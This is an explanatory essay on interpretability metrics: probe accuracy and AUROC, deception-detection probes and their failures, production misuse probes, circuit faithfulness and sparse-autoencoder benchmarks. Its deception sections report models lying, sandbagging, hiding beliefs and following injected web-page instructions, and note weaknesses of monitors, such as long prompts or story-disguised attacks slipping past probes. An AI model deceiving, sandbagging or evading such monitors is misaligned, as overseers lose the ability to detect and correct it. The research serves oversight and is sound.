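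Tigges and colleagues partly answer an old objection to feature visualizations, that a unit's strongest responses may be unrepresentative. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, describing the strong ones covers most of what a neuron does.

| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
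|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | An earlier language model | Neurons that an automated explanation fits, by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons with one function, or one that dominates | A majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

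Other work also suggests that a few neurons are enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of neurons needs no more active parts than one in terms of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for much the same purpose as a transcoder.

But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, shows that larger models need more neurons for each token. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must retain per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token.

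The same post warns that neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of by expert, and neurons measured within those groups looked almost as selective. So much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from the sorting. Goodfire's model may differ, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. These measurements concern how many neurons a model needs, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure itself in a separate labelling study.

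## Probe accuracy: reading a property from many examples

Researchers can test whether a model's activations contain information about a particular property without reading 286,000 neuron descriptions. They collect many inputs, label each one by whether it has the property, and train a probe to distinguish the two groups using only the activations. They then report the probe's accuracy on examples left out of its training. Like a particle counter, a probe gives one simple number for each of many cases.

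### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

This is the same sum that gives the strength of a feature, apart from the constant, but here labelled examples determine the weights. The usual method, logistic regression, converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the weights until examples with the property get probabilities near 1 and the others near 0. The language model does not change. For a text of many tokens, the simplest approach is to average s over all the tokens.

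To get a yes or no from a probe, researchers choose a threshold and flag any reply that scores above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The detection rate, the share of deceptive replies that are flagged, is 2 out of 3. The false-positive rate, the share of honest replies that are flagged, is 1 out of 4. Accuracy, the share of all replies that the probe gets right, is 5 out of 7.

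These three figures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½P(S⁺ = S⁻)

The example has 12 pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest reply. The probe scores the deceptive reply higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies above deceptive ones.

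### A probe for strategic deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. They trained one of their probes on data that contained no such deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers took a simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, and ran it through the model twice. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the same reply both times and left out its last five tokens, so the text broke off before it was clear whether the statement would be true. The probe's task was to identify from the activations which prompt the model had received.

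They then tried the probe on much richer situations, including these:

- **Role-play.** A character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- **Insider trading.** The model plays a trading bot that gets a tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to answer its boss's questions.
- **Sandbagging.** The model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

The AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the reported detection rate was at least 96%.

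Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary responses. When Cooney and colleagues used averages for both, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was evidently too low, so more than 1% of ordinary responses would have caused an alarm. The mistake does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

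Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the detection rate. Natarajan and colleagues also report that averaging over tokens caused errors and that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Later researchers found that such probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

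The labels in the tests are also open to doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that the insider-trading prompt gives the model an elaborate persona called Alpha, so the model may be playing a part without intending to deceive the real user. (Chughtai was also an author of the probe study.) Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false answers about itself may have been sincere. If a test labels such answers "deceptive", a perfect deception detector would score poorly on it.

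### What else the probe might be detecting

A counter is useful only if physicists know what sets it off, as the Fermilab group learned when it mistook hadrons for muons. A probe can fail in the same way. Training can settle on any weights that separate the labelled groups, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies the property.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such accompaniments. They had three language models answer factual questions both normally and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then measured how well probes ranked true answers above false ones.

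At first each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. To prevent this, they also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. A separate test set truth against obedience. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the true answer "(13)" above the false but correctly formatted "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

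| Probe | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, asks "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy, trained on paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

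The first probe in the table did well until both answers had the same prompt, when it fell below chance. Its score of 0.170 in the last column means it ranked the false answer that followed instructions as more truthful in about 83% of pairs. It seems to have learned partly to recognize whether a model is following instructions.

Obedience cannot be the whole explanation. Cundy's probe scored 0.901 with the flat-earther's prompt and only 0.032 on the test with brackets, even though a true answer goes against the instructions in both.

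The new probe's training data included questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so obedience no longer correlated with truth. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence that the change helped. Other properties probably still correlate with truth. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt.

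A probe may have this problem even if it works on new subjects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies may have shared a template, and the probe may have learned it.

### Control tasks

A probe may also do well because it has learned the task by itself. With enough adjustable values, it can memorize the right label for each word, even if the activations represent only which word it is. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this.

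They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

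| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorize almost anything. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from that layer.

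*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels in a control task. Its probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on one such task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels that depend on the word may be easy to learn because the activations already identify the word, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

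Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test for a particular shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Early states help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

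*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes were between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate, while probes trained on the real labels were right almost every time. Other researchers compare a probe with one trained on a null model, such as a randomly initialized network.

None of these controls would have exposed the problem with obedience. Random labels are unrelated to both truth and obedience, so a probe that detects obedience would fail the control task just as a probe that detects truth would, and would appear equally selective. Researchers can separate truth from obedience only with examples that have one without the other, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

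### Information the network may not use

Researchers intervene on a network's activations to check whether it uses what a probe reads, with mixed results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examines probes that detect when a model is about to make something up. Changing the activations along the probe's direction did not correct the answer in any of the seven models tested. The models may still use the information, since the change may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place, but the probe's accuracy here is not evidence that they do.

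*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more successful case, involving errors where models mix up items of information from their prompt. When the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, the researchers shifted the activations towards the probe's reading. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, without anyone supplying the right answer.

*Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not show whether the network depends on the information, because a newly trained probe may still find it elsewhere in the activations.

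### How many alarms are true

Even a probe that detects the right thing can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. If p is the share of responses that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. At the corrected role-play rates of 73.2% detection and 1% false positives, the probe catches about 73 of them and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only 73 of its 1,072 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

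The next table repeats this calculation for other cases, always with 1% false positives. The 43% comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which describes a probe for detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm.

| Share of responses with the behaviour | True alarms at 96% detection | At 73.2% | At 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
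| 1 in 10 | 91% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 43% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

When the behaviour is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. If 1 in 1,000 examples shows the behaviour, raising detection from 73.2% to 96% increases the share of alarms that are true only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would increase that share to 42%.

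Researchers could still learn something from the total without knowing which alarms are true, as physicists do when they subtract the expected background. If none of the 100,000 responses were deceptive, they would expect 1,000 alarms. A total of 1,072 is about 2.3 sigma above that. But this works only if they know the false-positive rate precisely. If the rate is 1.1% rather than 1%, they should expect 1,100 false alarms, and the excess disappears.

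False alarms also build up when a probe checks the same task repeatedly, which is another example of the look-elsewhere effect. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. The probe had to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material it read. Gao ran each case ten times, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. With the threshold set so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. A strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe attempts, but AUROC averages over all pairs of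 examples, so it can be high even when safe attempts get the highest scores.

Thresholds did not always hold on new data either. Two other monitors in the study, set for at most 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Setting a threshold also takes more data than some benchmarks provide. To be 95% confident of a false-positive rate of at most 5%, Gao's procedure needs at least 59 independent safe tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. One benchmark had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold.

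### Deception in new settings

Several groups have tried deception probes on other models and other kinds of lie. Their AUROCs are mostly well below those of the original study:

| Study | Model | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Original study | Insider trading, sandbagging | Above 0.96 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Average of ten datasets | 0.689 |
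| Yoo and Skapars | Llama 3.1 8B | Two versions of insider trading | 0.874 and 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama 3.1 8B | Sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Two Qwen models | Lies the prompt asked for | 0.91 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Two Qwen models | Lies the model was trained to tell | 0.75 |

The probe's scores on Gemma varied widely between datasets. With the original prompts, it scored 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies and 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. When they picked the best prompts for each dataset afterwards, the average rose to 0.797. But to choose prompts this way, someone monitoring a model would have to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

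When a probe fails on new data, the activations often still contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and got the low scores in the table. Probes trained directly on each of the other datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 on the same model. So the activations did distinguish honest from deceptive responses, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that worked mainly for role-play. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe 100 directions in the activations and kept the 19 that seemed most general. This raised one insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

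In the most demanding test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, and read the models' written reasoning to check that they held the relevant belief. One version believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

On these models, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold set on ordinary responses was almost useless. Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

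Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other evidence.

Probes for less elusive properties have worked better on new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on artificial conversations and tested it on six outside datasets, including medical notes and dialogues about mental health. It ranked examples about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved it. But its detection rate was 43%, as shown in the table of alarms, compared with 55% for the best language model.

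### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies already use probes to look for misuse. Every request needs checking, so it matters that the check uses little computation. A probe adds little because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

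*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes the evidence in long prompts. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is about −1.

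Relying on the highest-scoring tokens instead can make a probe flag harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many tokens that could score high by chance. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. It still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

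Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to a language model. The combined system made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of real traffic, the latter figure according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

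A second stage helps with rare behaviour because it examines only the alarms. Suppose it receives the 73 true and 999 false alarms from the earlier example, and confirms 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 66 true and 10 false alarms remain, so 87% of the remaining alarms are true. If both stages make the same mistakes, for instance by treating fiction as deception, many more false alarms will get through.

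## Dataset-wide metrics for circuits and learned features

A probe's accuracy measures how well researchers can read one property from a network. To judge an explanation of how the network carries out a whole task, they need to score the explanation itself, usually by averaging over hundreds or thousands of inputs. Three common scores are faithfulness for circuits, loss recovered for learned features, and automated scores for feature descriptions.

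### Circuit faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the network's performance that remains when only the circuit can respond to the input.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone. The next word should be "Mary". They run the model on a second sentence that differs in a chosen way, such as having another right answer, and record the activations. They then run the original sentence but hold every connection outside the circuit at its value from the second one. The quantity m is the model's preference for "Mary" over the second sentence's answer, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

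faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m(empty) is the preference for the empty circuit, where every connection keeps its value from the second sentence. Suppose the preference is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test. The faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

A circuit that contains the whole network always has a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Their distance score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best, and their performance score is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The performance score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push the model towards the wrong answer. Such a circuit does the task better than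 the full network, so it describes the network poorly.

### Loss recovered and automated scoring

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations at one point in a network into a small number of active features, chosen from thousands, and then rebuilds the activations from those features. To see how much the rebuilding loses, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure its loss, or prediction error. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the usual formula, which is equivalent to this:

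loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is the loss with those activations set to zero. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%.

A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a third on geometric average. The score still sounds excellent because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction recovers most of the difference.

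Researchers also want few features to be active at once, so they usually compare autoencoders on both measures. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder of unlimited size could do perfectly on both without explaining anything. It could have a separate feature for every possible activation pattern, and so rebuild each pattern with one active feature.

Automated scoring tests descriptions of features much as Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons. In SAEBench, a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages also activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so it tests whether the description captures when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the model's output.

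### What the benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues compared methods of finding circuits on four tasks, using models from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B. They included circuits of randomly chosen connections as a null model to test whether a method picks the right ones. The table shows some of their distance scores, where lower is better. The last column is an AUROC, where higher is better. It measures how well each method ranked the true connections above the others in a small model they trained with a known circuit.

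| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

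Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection, which takes little computation. It did far better than random circuits on every test, though less well on the harder questions. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, and it involves no interventions. On two of the Llama tests, it did worse than picking connections at random.

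Exact patching changes each connection in turn and measures the real effect. It was the best method on GPT-2, but it ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance, even though measuring real effects should make it the most accurate method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single changes may not predict the effect of many changes together.

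A second part of MIB tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. In 17 + 25, for example, the model has to carry a one. Researchers pick the features they think represent the carried digit and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they picked the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. On this test with Llama, features trained specifically to represent the carried digit gave the predicted answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 47% for individual neurons and 38% for sparse autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features were no better than neurons for this purpose.

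MIB led to a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team resampled the data repeatedly and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Its method had some of the best distance scores, but its results for Llama on multiple-choice questions were mixed. Compared with circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients, its circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly (a performance score of 1.22, up from 1.05) but behaved less like the model (a distance score of 0.45, up from 0.14).

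Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench's eight metrics to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The metrics include loss recovered, automated scoring, and tests of how well the features separate concepts. For example, one test checks whether changing a few features can switch a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

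Larger autoencoders generally had higher loss recovered and better automated scores, but most designs got worse at separating concepts as they grew. One reason is absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because narrower features are active in its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be active on only 95% of them. Someone using that feature to find every word starting with S would do worse with the larger autoencoder.

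The main exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time. It was slightly worse than some other autoencoders on loss recovered but scored best on five of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

### An audit of the metrics

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later tested six of its metrics and recommended abandoning two (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). One, spurious correlation removal, measures whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when identifying professions. The other, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the features for one category damages only the classifier for that category.

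Chanin first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The scores varied by about 0.2% of their average on a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, but by 23% on targeted probe perturbation with 50 features switched off. The average score on the perturbation metric was 0.094, and two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably distinguish them.

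When Chanin switched off 500 features, scores on both metrics fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. He also used SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the features are known, an autoencoder can be constructed with perfect features. On spurious correlation removal, this autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

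These results weaken one of SAEBench's main findings. The Matryoshka design did best on five metrics, including the two that Chanin rejects. Its lead on the other three may still be real, but Chanin also found that most metrics cannot distinguish closely related designs. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated them. On several of the rest, a different variant won in each round of training.

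### The case against early numbers

Two years before this audit, Olah and Jermyn had argued that interpretability researchers should not rely heavily on summary statistics yet. They begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that have the same average, spread and correlation but look completely different on a graph. One is a loose line, one is a smooth curve, and in the other two, the correlation depends on a single outlying point.

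Such numbers are safer to rely on in a mature field, where researchers have only a few hypotheses to choose between. A physicist can design a measurement for which two theories of gravity predict different results. But a nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so no measurement designed to choose between the listed sources would have identified the right one.

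Olah and Jermyn are particularly critical of papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. Error bars cannot show whether the metric tracks the property. They call this practice a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science" and suspect that it persists partly because a familiar graph of a single number is easy to defend.

Their own group had made this mistake. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the strength of each active feature. The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this with a different penalty on a feature of strength x:

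penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bx)

The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. With A and B both equal to 1, the L1 and tanh penalties are both about 0.1 for a feature of strength 0.1. For a feature of strength 5, the L1 penalty is 5 but the tanh penalty is only about 1, so it does little to weaken the feature during training.

By the usual measures, the new autoencoders were better, often by a wide margin. They recovered more of the loss for a given number of active features. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. The cause was a large number of features that were active very often, the worst of them more than 10% of the time. The researchers tried many settings and could not correct this, so they put the method aside. (A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes such work, uses a tanh penalty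 again in another kind of autoencoder.)

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises almost the opposite worry, that researchers accept appealing explanations without enough statistical testing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. These false positives came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests, which is a version of the look-elsewhere effect.

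In interpretability, the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights. Many saliency maps had failed when tested against this null model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar failures for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Automated scoring seems vulnerable too. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched those of trained autoencoders on automated scoring, sparse probing and tests that edit the model's behaviour.

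The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and compare the results. If B is the number of random networks, the probability of getting such a good score without any learning is approximately:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or about 5%. If none do, p is about 1%, the lowest value possible with 100 networks. Reaching the physicists' five sigma this way would take about 3.5 million random networks.

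In one experiment, researchers used probes to read from BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. A random network still passes on information about which words the review contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a negative review. Guessing is therefore too low a baseline, because a probe can beat it using information that was already in the words.

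This does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes read only an average over all the words, and the later layers did show a growing advantage over the random copies. Two other experiments gave clearer evidence of learning:

- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies, and by much less than they had beaten guessing.
- **Places.** The researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They kept the model's initial representation of each word and randomized only the later layers. That initial representation already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

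Blackett's photographs of argon served a similar purpose in 1924, but interpretability researchers can tailor the comparison to a particular question. They can randomize all of a network's weights to test whether training matters at all, or randomize only the later layers to test what those layers add.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Comparison with random networks cannot solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If researchers keep either component and hold the other at 0, the output is still right for every input. The circuits A alone, B alone, and A and B together therefore all have perfect faithfulness, although only the last describes the whole network.

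Researchers need a different intervention to distinguish the three circuits, because the circuits agree on all inputs and the two smallest are the same size. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

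### How much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much a discovered circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The study covers three small language models and three tasks. The researchers created 100 versions of each dataset by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the original and allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each version.

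They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The index averaged 0.56. At that value, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. On average, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs.

The choice of settings could matter even more. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a date range with a later year, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The circuits disagreed with the full model at almost the same rate, 19% and 20% of the time, but they shared only 3 connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Readers shown only one of the circuits and its error rate could not have known that the other existed.

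Some of the variation comes from the networks themselves. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that it typically varied between inputs by about half its average. The fast approximations that most researchers use added further variation, often larger than the average effect. Better approximations should reduce this added variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes one that gave more stable circuits than the standard method in many tests and about equally stable ones in the rest.

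Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. They acknowledge that the index treats every connection as equally important, so an unstable circuit could still have a stable core.

### An average over two mechanisms

Resampling shows how uncertain an average is, but a perfectly stable average can still be misleading. Suppose researchers test two networks on 100 prompts, 60 with one wording and 40 with another. Network 1 uses only component P for the first wording and only component Q for the second. Network 2 uses both components on every prompt, with P contributing 60% of the effect and Q 40%. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits:

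| Circuit | Network 1, first wording (60 prompts) | Network 1, second wording (40 prompts) | Network 1, average | Network 2, every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q only | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages are identical, although the networks work differently. The difference matters if somebody switches off P to prevent a behaviour. This always removes 60% of the effect in Network 2, but it does nothing in Network 1 when someone uses the second wording.

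Wu and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 Small. To study how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, they identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another sentence, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

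*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a similar result for the Mary and John task. The circuits for individual prompts clustered by sentence structure, and each cluster had its own way of identifying the right name.

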